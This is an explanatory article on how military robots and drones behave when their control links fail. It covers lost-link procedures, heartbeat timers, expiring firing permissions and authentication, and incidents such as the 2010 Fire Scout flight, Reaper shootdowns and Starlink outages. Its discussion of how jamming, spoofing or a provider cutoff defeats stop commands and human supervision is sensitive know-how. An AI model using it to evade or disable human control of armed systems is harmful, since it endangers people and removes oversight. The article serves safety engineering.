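# Military robots that lose contact: communication failure, protected control channels and secure shutdown

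## How humans control a military robot, and what a broken link takes away

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that an armed force uses to watch, carry supplies, clear mines or fight. The term covers flying drones, ground vehicles, boats and submarines. People supervise most of them from a distance over a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the robot and reports back from it. This link can fail because hills block it, equipment breaks or an enemy attacks it. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a robot does when it loses contact, and they also have to prevent outsiders from sending it commands. These two tasks conflict because a stop signal that gets through easily is often easy to imitate.

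### The control chain

An operator controls the robot from a station, which may be a handheld unit, a laptop or a room full of screens. The station turns the operator's inputs into digital messages and transmits them over the link. A receiver on the robot passes them to the onboard computer, which controls the motors and, on an armed robot, the circuits that fire the weapon. The robot sends back its position, speed, fuel level, faults, camera pictures and weapon status. The onboard computer also does a lot without instructions, such as keeping an aircraft level or steering between points on a map, so a robot that loses its link rarely crashes at once and instead continues with whatever its software prescribes.

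In civil aviation, the link carries the pilot's control movements to the aircraft and the aircraft's status back to the pilot, under *Annex 10 — Aeronautical Telecommunications* (2021), a standard from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), a national version of the same rules, sorts the link's messages into eight priority classes, with flight control messages first and routine status reports sixth.

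The link itself can consist of many components in series or in parallel, according to the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. Suppose that a satellite connection needs four components and each works 99% of the time. All four then work at the same time about 96% of the time. With a second, independent connection of the same quality, at least one connection would work about 99.8% of the time, but a single jammer that blocks both would remove this benefit.

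Weapons need a stricter procedure than steering. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that firing require at least two independent messages in the right order, each from a separate action by the controller. If the controller is a human and the link is lost, no new attack can begin. But the guide also allows the controller to be software, in which case the attack might not depend on the link.

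### What supervision requires

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists three conditions for human supervision. The operator must know the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of intervening, either a communication link or physical controls. When the link breaks, the operator loses both the camera picture and the stop button, so having plenty of time is of little use.

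How much a broken link matters depends on the kind of control. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes machines that stop after each task and wait for human approval ("in the loop"), machines that carry on unless a human intervenes ("on the loop"), and machines that no human can observe and correct in time ("out of the loop"). When the link fails, a robot that needs approval for each shot does not shoot, but one that fires unless someone objects keeps firing and is now out of the loop, though no one chose to put it there.

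Scharre says the possible damage depends on how hazardous the task is and how long a fault lasts before a human can correct it. A communication outage lengthens that time. In Scharre's extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type may share the fault. A working link does not guarantee effective human control. The ICRC warns that operators may trust a machine too readily, lose track of events, or feel less responsible for harm the machine does.

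### How links fail

Communication can fail without enemy action. A robot may drive out of range or behind a hill. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots in Military Operations*, call communications in cities and mountains highly unreliable and note that robots on different floors of one building may be unable to keep in regular radio contact. Congestion occurs when too many users share the available frequencies, so messages arrive late or not at all. Equipment can also fail at either end, for example when the robot's antenna breaks or the control station's computer crashes.

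Jamming drowns out the signal with a stronger one. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as a forged command, or a forged satellite-navigation signal that leads the robot off course while the control link appears to work normally. In a capture, the enemy physically holds the robot, its software and perhaps the secret keys that the rest of the fleet uses. US military slides from 2018, published by the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, list loss of communications, loss of the vehicle and enemy jamming or takeover as separate hazards.

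The causes of a lost link are hard to tell apart from on board the robot. A receiver delivers no valid messages whether it is behind a hill or being jammed. A raised noise level may point to jamming, but a faulty radio nearby can also raise it. The silence may also be deliberate, since radio traffic gives the enemy clues, as Young and Kott note. The US Department of Defense therefore wants robots that can distinguish a planned loss of communications from an unexpected one.

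### When silence counts as a lost link

Software can detect a missing message only by measuring the time since the last one. Control stations therefore send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that shows the link still works. A link is lost when the robot has received no valid message from its operators for longer than a set time. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, the manual for part of a widely used open-source autopilot, gives a default of 10 seconds. An aircraft flying at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in that time. A shorter limit reduces unsupervised flight but causes more false alarms.

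A heartbeat tests the link in only one direction. According to the ArduPilot manual, its arrival on the aircraft does not show that the ground station can receive anything back. The operator may have no picture at all while the autopilot registers a working link. ICAO's definition is better here because it depends on whether the pilot can actively manage the flight. Under that definition, an interruption can be excessive delay or corrupted data as well as a loss of signal, and the link counts as lost once the interruption lasts longer than a set decision time.

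A robot also needs a rule for what to do when contact returns. ArduPilot by default resumes the interrupted mission when the heartbeat returns, while the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority requires the pilot to act first. Automatic resumption is convenient for a survey drone but looks unwise for an armed one, because the target may have gone by the time the link returns. The US Department of Defense describes a drone that receives a command to fire just before the link breaks, and recommends that the drone and its weapons should default to a planned or expected state on reconnection.

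### Lost-link procedures

A lost-link procedure is what a robot's designers or operators have programmed it to do when it loses its link. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for another open-source autopilot, ranks the options by severity, from a warning through holding, returning and landing to stopping the motors and terminating the flight. By default, the aircraft first holds for a set delay, which gives the user a chance to notice and override the next action. If two faults call for different actions, the more severe one applies. Military designers can also have the robot continue its mission or destroy itself, but all of these procedures, including PX4's, are dangerous in some settings.

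| Procedure | What the robot does | A situation in which it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stops, hovers or circles | It waits within range of enemy fire |
| Return | Goes back to its launch site or another set point | It arrives among its own troops with a live weapon |
| Land | Comes down where it is | A crowd or enemy troops are below |
| Continue | Carries on with its last orders | Civilians have entered the area since the orders went out |
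| Shut down | Cuts its motors | A ground vehicle is on a slope and rolls into people |
| Self-destruct | Destroys itself | Friendly troops are next to it |

The US Department of Defense includes a runaway vehicle and a vehicle that returns armed among its examples of what can go wrong. According to its guide, what counts as a "safe state" depends on circumstances. For example, a live weapon is unsafe in storage but acceptable during an engagement.

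The right procedure depends on what the designers most want to protect. ArduPilot's ordinary lost-link routine is meant to save the aircraft. Its advanced version, written for the Outback Challenge flying competition, protects people outside a fixed boundary. If the aircraft crosses that boundary, the autopilot deliberately crashes it by cutting the throttle and pushing the control surfaces to their limits. Nobody can reverse this once it starts, and it works only if the user has already entered a particular number in the settings. Procedures can also follow one another. For example, the manual suggests circling for a minute or so and then flying home by a set route.

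### Stop or continue

An enemy who knows how a robot responds to a lost link can exploit that response by choosing when to jam the signal. If the robots are programmed to stop, jamming can halt a whole fleet when its owners most need it. Programming them to continue lets the enemy cut off human control while the weapons remain active. Better radios make jamming harder, but they don't remove the need to choose between stopping and continuing.

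There is a military case for letting a robot continue its mission after it loses contact. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which commanders state their purpose and limits and leave subordinates to act without further orders. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that this model suits advanced robots better than "meaningful human control", which in their view assumes machines with little autonomy and close management of each step. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention) has also replaced that phrase with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But Hepworth and colleagues reach mixed conclusions about whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. A lieutenant out of contact can notice that an order no longer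 makes sense, and a robot's owners would have to show by testing that its software does the same in conditions that an enemy is trying to make unfamiliar.

Whether an operator can still stop a robot when the link is jammed depends on how the off-switch works. A stop command must reach the robot, and jamming can block it. An expiring permission is authority to act that lapses unless a human renews it, so the operator can end the action by sending nothing. Jamming can block a renewal and end the permission earlier than the operator intended, but it cannot extend the permission.

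Suppose a permission lasts 60 seconds and the station renews it every 10. The robot can miss up to five renewals in a row without losing its permission. If the link fails for good, the permission expires 50 to 60 seconds later. A longer permission tolerates more interference but leaves the weapon active for longer with nobody watching.

The drawback is that a jammer can now end the action. Designers can reduce this problem by giving different functions different permissions. Permission to fire might lapse after a minute, while permission to steer, avoid collisions and return home lasts for hours. The US Department of Defense similarly recommends that during unexpected communication problems, a weapon should engage only targets that a human selected beforehand, and that approvals already given should expire after a time that suits the mission. Under jamming, a fleet built this way would keep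 its machines but temporarily lose its firepower, which some commanders will still find unacceptable.

### Why encryption is not enough

An expiring permission works only if the clock is right and nobody has tampered with the messages or the software. In computer security, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read a message, and integrity means that nobody has altered it on the way. Authentication checks that a message comes from an authorised sender and has not been altered. Availability means that the message gets through when someone needs it. Replay is an attack in which an enemy records a genuine message, such as an order to return to base, and sends it again later.

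Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. By itself, it provides little beyond confidentiality. An enemy can record an encrypted order and replay it later, and the robot may obey unless the message carries a timestamp or running number and the receiver rejects old messages. With some encryption methods, an attacker can also change a command by altering the scrambled text, without being able to read it. Encryption doesn't protect against jamming, which can keep a stop command from reaching the robot at all. Keeping the link available requires other measures, such as more transmitting power, directional antennas, frequency changes or a second link by another route.

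Authentication can also block the owner's commands. If shellfire destroys the only station that holds the key, the robot will reject a genuine stop command from another station as if it were forged. Without authentication, however, anyone with a suitable radio can halt the fleet.

### Layers, and what they protect

People often suggest "multi-level security" as the remedy, but the term has two meanings. Strictly, it means one system that handles data of different classifications and enforces rules about where the data may flow. Computer scientists have also stated such rules formally. For example, a drone might store secret target data beside unclassified maintenance records, and the rules would keep a mechanic's laptop from reading the target data. A cheap jammer can still cut the link to a robot that fully meets this definition. Loosely, the term means several independent protections arranged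 so that one breach does not give control of the whole system, which is more clearly called "layered security."

Layers of protection help only if they fail separately. Two radios that share a battery do not count as two layers, because a dead battery disables both. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its autonomous navigation. It also wants the operator's abort function to be separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path, to prevent a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts.

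The layers must protect the machine, its control software and its off-switch. An enemy who captures the machine can take its weapon and search the machine for keys. An intruder in the control software can misuse the machine without capturing it. One US Department of Defense example is an uncrewed boat that someone takes over and steers into its own host ship. The owners must be able to use the off-switch at all times, and nobody else should be able to use it. Attacks on the software also threaten the off-switch, because an intruder who controls the robot's code can make the robot ignore a stop command or treat an expired permission as valid. A separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon when the permission runs out does not depend on that code.

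## The Fire Scout helicopter of 2010: a return-home routine that did not run

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout failed to start its lost-link procedure after operators at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with it during a test flight. Instead of turning back, the uncrewed helicopter flew into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Fire Scout is a reconnaissance aircraft about 7 metres long that Northrop Grumman built to fly from warships. Most of the public record consists of statements that Navy officers made to reporters over the following weeks. They establish fairly well what the helicopter did, but leave some doubt about why.

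### The flight of 2 August

The helicopter was supposed to fly a set route over Webster Field, an annex of the air station, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The control link failed about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter was then at 1,700 feet (about 520 metres), according to a statement by the programme manager, Captain Tim Dunigan, reproduced in *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010), a post on the Norwegian blog Grams Luftfartsblogg. The software should then have flown the helicopter straight back to the airfield and landed it, according to a Navy spokesman in Bumiller's *Navy Drone Violated Washington Airspace* (2010). Instead, the helicopter headed roughly north-northwest, covered 23 miles (37 km) and entered the restricted zone, some 40 miles from the city.

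The operators regained control by moving to another ground control station, where they restored the link and ordered the helicopter to Webster Field. It landed there undamaged (Cavas, 2010, *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma*). Since another station could reach the helicopter, the fault was probably in the original station or its connection rather than in the helicopter's receiver, though the Navy did not confirm this. The recovery depended on the helicopter accepting commands from more than one station. Under strict authentication, the spare station would need valid keys in advance.

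Reports differ on how long the helicopter was out of control. A Navy spokesman told CBS News about 20 minutes, and AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) gives the same figure. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30 minutes. Bumiller also wrote "a half-hour later", but directly after describing the entry into restricted airspace, so it is unclear whether the half-hour starts there or at the loss of the link. If it started at the entry, the helicopter would have had another 30 minutes to fly towards Washington, yet it never came closer than 40 miles. The distance of 23 miles fits either figure, since it works out to 69 miles an hour over 20 minutes or 46 over 30, both ordinary speeds for a helicopter. The 20-minute figure is better supported, and the longer one may include part of the flight home.

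The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and disclosed the incident on 25 August, after reporters asked about it. Flights were to resume on 20 September at Yuma, Arizona, where few people live. Flights at Webster Field were to resume only after engineers had validated new software.

### A command at the wrong moment

Dunigan blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures, and a Navy admiral called it a "software logic flaw". Neither phrase explains much. The most specific account is second-hand, from The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!*, which drew on reporting by the trade magazine Aviation Week. In that account, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the helicopter then abandoned the routine and flew on.

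Programmers call this kind of fault a race, because the result depends on which of two events the software handles first. Suppose the helicopter's software has two states. In the "linked" state the helicopter obeys its operators, and in the "returning" state it flies a stored route home. A timer restarts with every valid message, and when it runs out the software switches from linked to returning. Now suppose the timer runs out after 5 seconds and loading the stored route takes another 0.2 seconds. A delayed command arrives 0.1 seconds after loading starts. The software treats the command as proof that the link works, cancels the switch and goes back to waiting for orders. The link then goes silent again.

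This would explain a delay of a few seconds, but not a flight of 20 minutes. If the timer had restarted after the stray command, it would have run out again 5 seconds later and the helicopter would have turned for home. CBS News reported that there was no communication during the 20 minutes, so later commands cannot have kept resetting the timer. The software therefore probably had another defect. For example, the timer may have worked only once per flight, or the software may have recorded the lost link as already dealt with. This is an inference from the length of the flight, and the Navy's public statements do not describe the software in such detail.

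A Predator, an armed US drone, crashed in April 2015 after a similar clash. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link*, the aircraft drifted left during takeoff and the pilot corrected with right rudder. The link failed at the same moment, and the aircraft began an automatic takeoff. An emergency step keeps crew commands from interfering with the lost-link routine, but the sensor operator was slow to carry it out. The link came back briefly, the rudder command got through, and the Predator ran off the right side of the runway, causing about $4.66 million in damage. The command was genuine and had been sensible when the pilot gave it, so checking who sent it would not have prevented the crash.

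### Making the switch safe

A safer design adds a third state, in which the aircraft keeps flying home while it checks whether the link has really returned.

| State | What the aircraft does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Obeys its operators and restarts the timer at each valid message | The timer runs out |
| Returning | Flies the stored route and rejects ordinary flight commands | A station asks to take over |
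| Handover | Keeps flying the stored route while it exchanges several heartbeats with the station in both directions | The operator confirms and the aircraft is linked again, or the exchange fails and it goes on returning |

One part of the software should control the state and handle events one at a time. It would then finish processing either the timer or the command before starting on the other, and either order can be made safe. If the command comes first, the timer restarts and will run out again if nothing else arrives. If the timer comes first, the aircraft is already returning and the command has no effect.

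Session numbers let the aircraft reject delayed commands. Each period of contact gets its own number, and every command carries it. When the timer runs out, the aircraft closes the session and no longer accepts commands from before the break, even from the right sender. To regain control, a station has to open a new session, and the pilot has to check the aircraft's current position before giving an order. Session numbers would have blocked the Predator's rudder command, provided that the software had closed the session as soon as it began the automatic takeoff.

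The drawback is that the aircraft ignores some genuine commands for a few seconds. This is acceptable for steering but perhaps not for a stop command, since an operator may have only one brief chance to send it. Designers can let stop commands through in every state, but they then have to decide what a helicopter in the air should do when it receives one.

Software should also check directly whether the aircraft has lost contact and is not returning, instead of relying on a single alarm. A separate routine can do this once a second and start the return if the last valid message is too old and the aircraft is not already on its way back. With a 5-second limit, such a check would have turned the Fire Scout around within about 6 seconds of the stray command, whatever had gone wrong in the main program.

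If this also fails, a termination system can limit how far the aircraft flies. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* describes a parachute for the US military's Shadow reconnaissance drone. It can open on command, or automatically when the uplink fails or the drone leaves its area and nobody can intervene. The engine stops first so that it does not damage the parachute. The system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, so it does not cover the whole flight.

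Ordinary test flights are a poor way to find race conditions. The Navy said that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours without a similar incident. Suppose that a command falls into the vulnerable gap in one lost link out of a hundred. Over 50 lost links, the fault would have a 61% chance of never appearing. Testers are much more likely to find it on a simulator, by sending a command at every hundredth of a second during the switch.

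### Links that broke at the keyboard

Captain Patrick Smith, a later programme manager, said the Navy had corrected the software fault, according to a press report republished by Bokh Defence (2011). But other software problems remained. In June 2011 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, submitted a critical report on the Fire Scout. According to a passage quoted by CDR Salamander in *Fire Scout Early Fielding Report*, the link was lost when an operator deleted a target from the target list during flight, and the crew had to run the emergency procedure to regain control.

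Routine editing at the control station broke the link; no hill, jammer or broken antenna was involved. The quoted passage does not explain how this happened. The target list and the link may have shared a program, so that an error in one stopped the other.

The heartbeat should depend on whether the operator can still send commands, and on as little else as possible. Sending it from a separate program would protect it from a fault in the target list, but that program might go on sending heartbeats after the operator's screen has frozen.

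The testers also found that the main and backup radio links "would drop out unexpectedly" even in good conditions, according to a newspaper account published by UAS Vision. The helicopter completed 29 of 58 missions from the frigate Halyburton. On the same ship, a headset cord pressed the space bar and started a self-destruct countdown. The testers noted that earlier trials had not included bad weather or electronic attack.

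Navy managers accepted many of the criticisms but disputed how the testers counted failures. Rear Admiral Bill Shannon objected to calling a five-hour mission incomplete because of a five-minute dropout, according to Breaking Defense (2011). Smith said the data link's reliability was "in the high 90 percentages" and compared the dropouts to those of any radio system.

Both sides have a point, because they were measuring different things. Losing the link for five minutes in five hours leaves it working 98.3% of the time, which may be enough for a surveillance mission. For supervision, the length of each gap matters more than the total time lost. Three hundred one-second gaps would add up to the same five minutes but cause little trouble. In a single five-minute gap, a helicopter flying at 69 miles an hour covers almost 6 miles.

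### How long to wait

The software therefore has to ignore short gaps and react to long ones, and someone has to choose how long a gap to allow. For example, 100 robots might each expect one heartbeat a second. Each heartbeat has an independent 10% chance of going missing, and a robot starts its lost-link procedure after five misses in a row.

A false trigger begins when one heartbeat arrives and the next five all fail. The chance of this in any given second is 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or 9 in a million. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the expected number for 100 robots is 100 × 3,600 × 0.000009, or about 3.2 false triggers an hour. For *N* robots, a loss rate *p* and a limit of *k* misses, the expected number per hour is about 3,600 × *N* × (1 − *p*) × *pᵏ*, as long as triggers are rare.

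The table shows the results of this formula for three limits and two loss rates. The distances are based on a speed of 31 metres a second, the Fire Scout's average if it flew its 23 miles in 20 minutes.

| Misses in a row | False triggers, 10% loss | False triggers, 20% loss | Distance before the robot reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 an hour | 92 an hour | 155 m |
| 7 | One every 31 hours | 3.7 an hour | 217 m |
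| 10 | One every 3.5 years | One every 34 hours | 310 m |

At a 10% loss rate, each additional miss allowed makes false triggers ten times rarer and adds 31 metres to the distance the robot travels unsupervised. Raising the limit from five misses to ten doubles that distance, and most of the increase is unnecessary because a limit of seven or eight already makes false triggers uncommon. But if the loss rate doubles to 20%, a limit of five produces almost 30 times as many false triggers.

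The formula multiplies the 10% by itself, which is valid only if each miss is independent of the others. Jamming breaks that assumption, because while a jammer is on, one miss makes further misses almost certain, both for that robot and for every other robot in range. A jammer that transmits for 12 seconds can trigger all 100 robots at once, whether the limit is five or ten, even though the calculated rate for a limit of ten was one such event in years.

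Friendly radios can also interrupt a control link. In September 2020 a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, lost its uplink while landing in Kuwait because another crew was trying to launch a second Reaper on the same frequency, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2021). The aircraft veered off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage. Designers should therefore set the timer using recordings of how long real gaps last, including gaps under deliberate jamming, and not rely on an average loss rate alone.

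Counting only consecutive misses also leaves a loophole. A jammer that transmits for four seconds and pauses for one would block about 80% of the heartbeats without producing five misses in a row. The timer would keep restarting while few commands got through. A second rule, such as triggering when half of the last 60 heartbeats are missing, would catch this.

The robot can stop firing or hold its position early and wait longer before it turns for home. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, tested how much the length of the wait matters to air traffic controllers. Twelve retired controllers managed simulated traffic near Los Angeles that included one drone. In some runs the drone lost its link and turned back after one minute, and in others after eight. Safety, efficiency and workload did not differ significantly between the two waits, or between either wait and runs in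 which nothing went wrong. With only twelve participants, the study could have missed a small effect. The drone also always followed its procedure, so the results don't show how controllers would cope with an aircraft that departs from it, as the Fire Scout did.

### Shot down by their own side

Admiral James Winnefeld, who headed the command responsible for defending US airspace, faced a choice between letting the Fire Scout run out of fuel and perhaps crash in a field, and shooting it down, possibly over houses. Fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control, according to CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*. The headline is somewhat overstated, since Winnefeld told AFP that the military was "not close" to shooting. The fighters would have given commanders the option to shoot.

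The Washington Post's *War zones*, an investigation of more than 400 major US military drone crashes since 2001, found that communication links had failed or faltered in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. Few of these drones were shot down, but a Reaper over Afghanistan was, eleven months before the Fire Scout incident.

On 13 September 2009 the Reaper was on a combat mission when its crew lost control of it and it stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghanistan. A crewed aircraft shot it down in a remote area, with no reports of civilian injuries, according to the Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the order to shoot it down came only after all attempts to regain control had failed.

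*F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) adds details from leaked Pentagon documents, as reported by the New York Times. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan when an F-15E fighter hit it with a missile that destroyed the engine. The ground controller regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the aircraft into a mountainside.

The Air Force's statement gives no cause for the loss of control. The Register wrote that the Reaper had failed to follow its safety protocols, which is plausible given its course. But the Reaper could also have flown that course if the routine worked correctly and the stored route was wrong. In that case, the remedy would be better checks on the route before takeoff rather than a change to the software.

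The evidence of a lost link is weaker for the Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large jet-powered strike drone that came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine in October 2024. Videos and wreckage indicate that a Russian fighter flying close to it shot it down over Ukrainian-held territory. Many observers inferred that the operators had lost control and that Russia wanted to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands. Russia gave no public explanation at the time, so the lost link and any role for Ukrainian jamming remain guesses. If Russia meant to protect the technology, it only partly succeeded, because the Ukrainians recovered the wreckage.

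Fighters are an unreliable way to bring down a drone that has lost contact, because a fighter has to be close enough to arrive in time and its pilot needs somewhere safe for the wreck to fall. The Reaper was over empty mountains, and the S-70 apparently already had a fighter beside it. The Fire Scout was flying towards a capital city, and its operators regained control before the fighters had taken off.

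## Fleets on a weak network: Navy drone boats and DARPA's CODE aircraft

The Fire Scout's operators lost contact with one helicopter and found another station that could reach it, but operators of a fleet on a shared network can lose contact with every machine at once and may have no other station to use. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off about two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats during a test off the California coast. Operations stopped for almost an hour, according to MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story based partly on internal Navy documents.

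### The boats off California

The Navy wants such boats, which look like speedboats without seats, for a possible conflict with China. Reuters did not give the day of the outage, but it was probably 18 August. *Starlink users around the world report connectivity problems* (Combs, 2025) describes the outage that day as the second significant one in less than a month. SpaceX had not yet commented on the cause when it-daily (2025) covered the outage.

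The Navy already knew the network was weak. In April 2025 it had tested several boats and flying drones together in California, and Starlink had trouble carrying the data needed to control them all. The Navy's safety report said that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also faulted radios from the company Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the August outage, the connection dropped intermittently during another series of tests, and the causes were not immediately clear.

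Overload is easier to fix than an outage because supervision needs very little data. Suppose 24 boats share 40 megabits per second and each sends 4 megabits per second of video. Ten boats would fill the network. But if each boat sends a 100-byte heartbeat every second, all 24 heartbeats use only about 0.05% of the capacity. A network that sends heartbeats and stop commands first could keep the fleet under supervision after the video fails. The civil aviation rules on message priority require the same treatment for flight control messages. The Navy can set such priorities in its own equipment but would need SpaceX's help to apply them inside Starlink.

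The boats' lost-link procedure is not public. Reuters described them as "bobbing", which suggests that they had stopped. They may have been programmed to stop when they lost the link, or they may already have been waiting for orders. How they stopped also matters, because a boat that holds its position runs its engine against the current, while one that shuts down would drift almost 2 km in an hour in a one-knot current. It is not known whether the crews had another way to stop a boat that kept going.

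Stopping can be dangerous in a fleet. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a test in July and another had hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks before that test, a boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. A fault of that kind may prevent a stop command from working even over a perfect satellite link, if the command has to pass through the autonomy software to reach the engine. A heartbeat signal that tests only the radio would not detect the fault.

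### For and against Starlink

Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, defends the Navy's use of Starlink. It is cheap, available now and usable almost everywhere, and he thinks these advantages outweigh the risk that an outage disrupts a military operation. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies points out that without Starlink the US government would have no global communications network in low orbit. The network had close to 10,000 satellites in April 2026, so an enemy would have to destroy many of them to disable it.

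Democratic lawmakers have warned against depending on one company for crucial military services. In response to such concerns, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems". That may be true of the department as a whole, but the boats still lost their connection in August.

Clark's argument is convincing for video and routine data, which a fleet can do without for an hour, but weaker for the stop command. Having thousands of satellites also protects the network when some of them break, but not when the software they all depend on fails. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, examined the earlier outage of 24 July 2025, which lasted about two and a half hours. Every region lost service at once, whereas broken satellites would have made service come and go as they passed overhead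 on their orbits of 91 to 95 minutes. ThousandEyes concluded that the central software that directs traffic across the network had failed, and a Starlink vice president also blamed internal software.

### Two links that fail together

The obvious remedy is a second link. How much it helps depends on how often one event disables both links.

If each link is down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. If a tenth of each link's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a power cut at the control station, that cause takes down both links 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time. Each link is also down 0.9% of the time from independent failures, which coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time, or 0.0081%. In total, both links are down about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often as if all failures were independent.

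If each of two links is down a fraction *p* of the time and a share *β* of its failures is common to both, both are down at once for about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² of the time. The first term is usually much larger, so a third link with the same shared weakness would reduce the time without any link only from 0.108% to 0.100%.

The same arithmetic applies to a separate stop channel. Operators need it most when the main link is down, so the important number is the chance that the stop channel is also down then.

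| Share of failures in common | Both links down | Hours a year | Chance that the stop channel is down when the main link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 | 1% |
| One in 100 | 0.02% | 1.7 | 2% |
| One in 10 | 0.11% | 9.5 | 11% |
| One in 2 | 0.50% | 44 | 50% |

A stop channel that works 99% of the time overall may thus work only 89% of the time when someone needs it. Testing each channel separately would not show this, because both would pass at 99%. Testers have to switch off each thing the channels might share and see whether both go down. These could include the battery, antenna mast, control station, satellite provider and latest software update. Testers also have to try a jammer strong enough to cover both frequencies.

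These figures describe a single boat. In a fleet, a failure of the shared network usually cuts off all the boats at once, as a Starlink outage does. If the links of 24 boats instead failed independently 1% of the time, operators would be in contact with at least 23 of them about 98% of the time.

ThousandEyes advises companies to combine satellite service with fibre, cellular or other connections that do not depend on the same central software. A simple radio might be enough for a Navy stop channel near the coast. Farther out, the Navy could use a slow satellite service from another company, since a stop command is short.

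### A provider that can cut the service

Starlink's outages were accidents, but the provider can also cut the link on purpose. In September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory from Russia, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people quoted in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). RBC-Ukraine, citing the same Reuters investigation, wrote that SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones lost contact and that the shutdown also affected artillery units that used Starlink to help them aim.

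In October 2026 someone imposed a speed limit in Ukraine on terminals of Starshield, the military version of Starlink. For more than a week, the terminals stopped working when they moved faster than 160 km/h. The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026) reported that the limit hampered drones that intercept Russian attack drones, and that Ukraine cancelled some operations. A drone under such a limit would pass a link test on the ground but lose contact while chasing its target. Contact might return if the drone slowed down to circle, then fail again when it resumed the chase.

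*Ukraine's defense ministry says access to Starshield has been restored* reports that a Ukrainian officer told CNN that the connection sometimes dropped for 10 to 15 seconds and that the unit had lost far more equipment than usual. If a drone waits 10 seconds before treating the link as lost, gaps of that length would repeatedly trigger its lost-link procedure.

It is still unclear who ordered the limit. According to the Reuters explainer *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, Reuters' sources said the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal's said Musk gave it personally. Musk and US officials each said publicly that only the other side could have made the decision. After service returned, Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using it for attack drones. A Ukrainian presidential adviser replied that the country physically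 could not use Starlink for medium- and long-range attack drones.

The US military does not fully control the service either. SpaceX raised the monthly fee for Starshield on American LUCAS attack drones from $5,000 to $25,000, and some military personnel felt "held hostage" during the negotiations, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iran reportedly used Starlink to attack U.S. forces with drones*. But SpaceX's power to cut service can also be useful. After Ukraine found Starlink terminals on downed Russian drones, the company worked with Kyiv to disable unregistered terminals in Ukraine.

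A communications provider can cut a link without a secret key, so encryption and authentication do not protect against a cutoff. Like jamming, a cutoff can disarm a fleet whose permissions expire, or end human supervision of a fleet built to keep operating without contact. The provider may cause either outcome by accident. A second provider reduces both risks if it does not depend on the first provider's network or on the same government's approval.

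### CODE: a commander on a dial-up connection

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, took a different approach from the Navy's. It assumed that the link to the commander would be poor or missing, and its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme developed software that lets drones work together anyway. DARPA invited proposals in 2014 and planned to spend $54.3 million over three phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). One commander was to direct a team of existing aircraft, which at the time each needed at least one operator.

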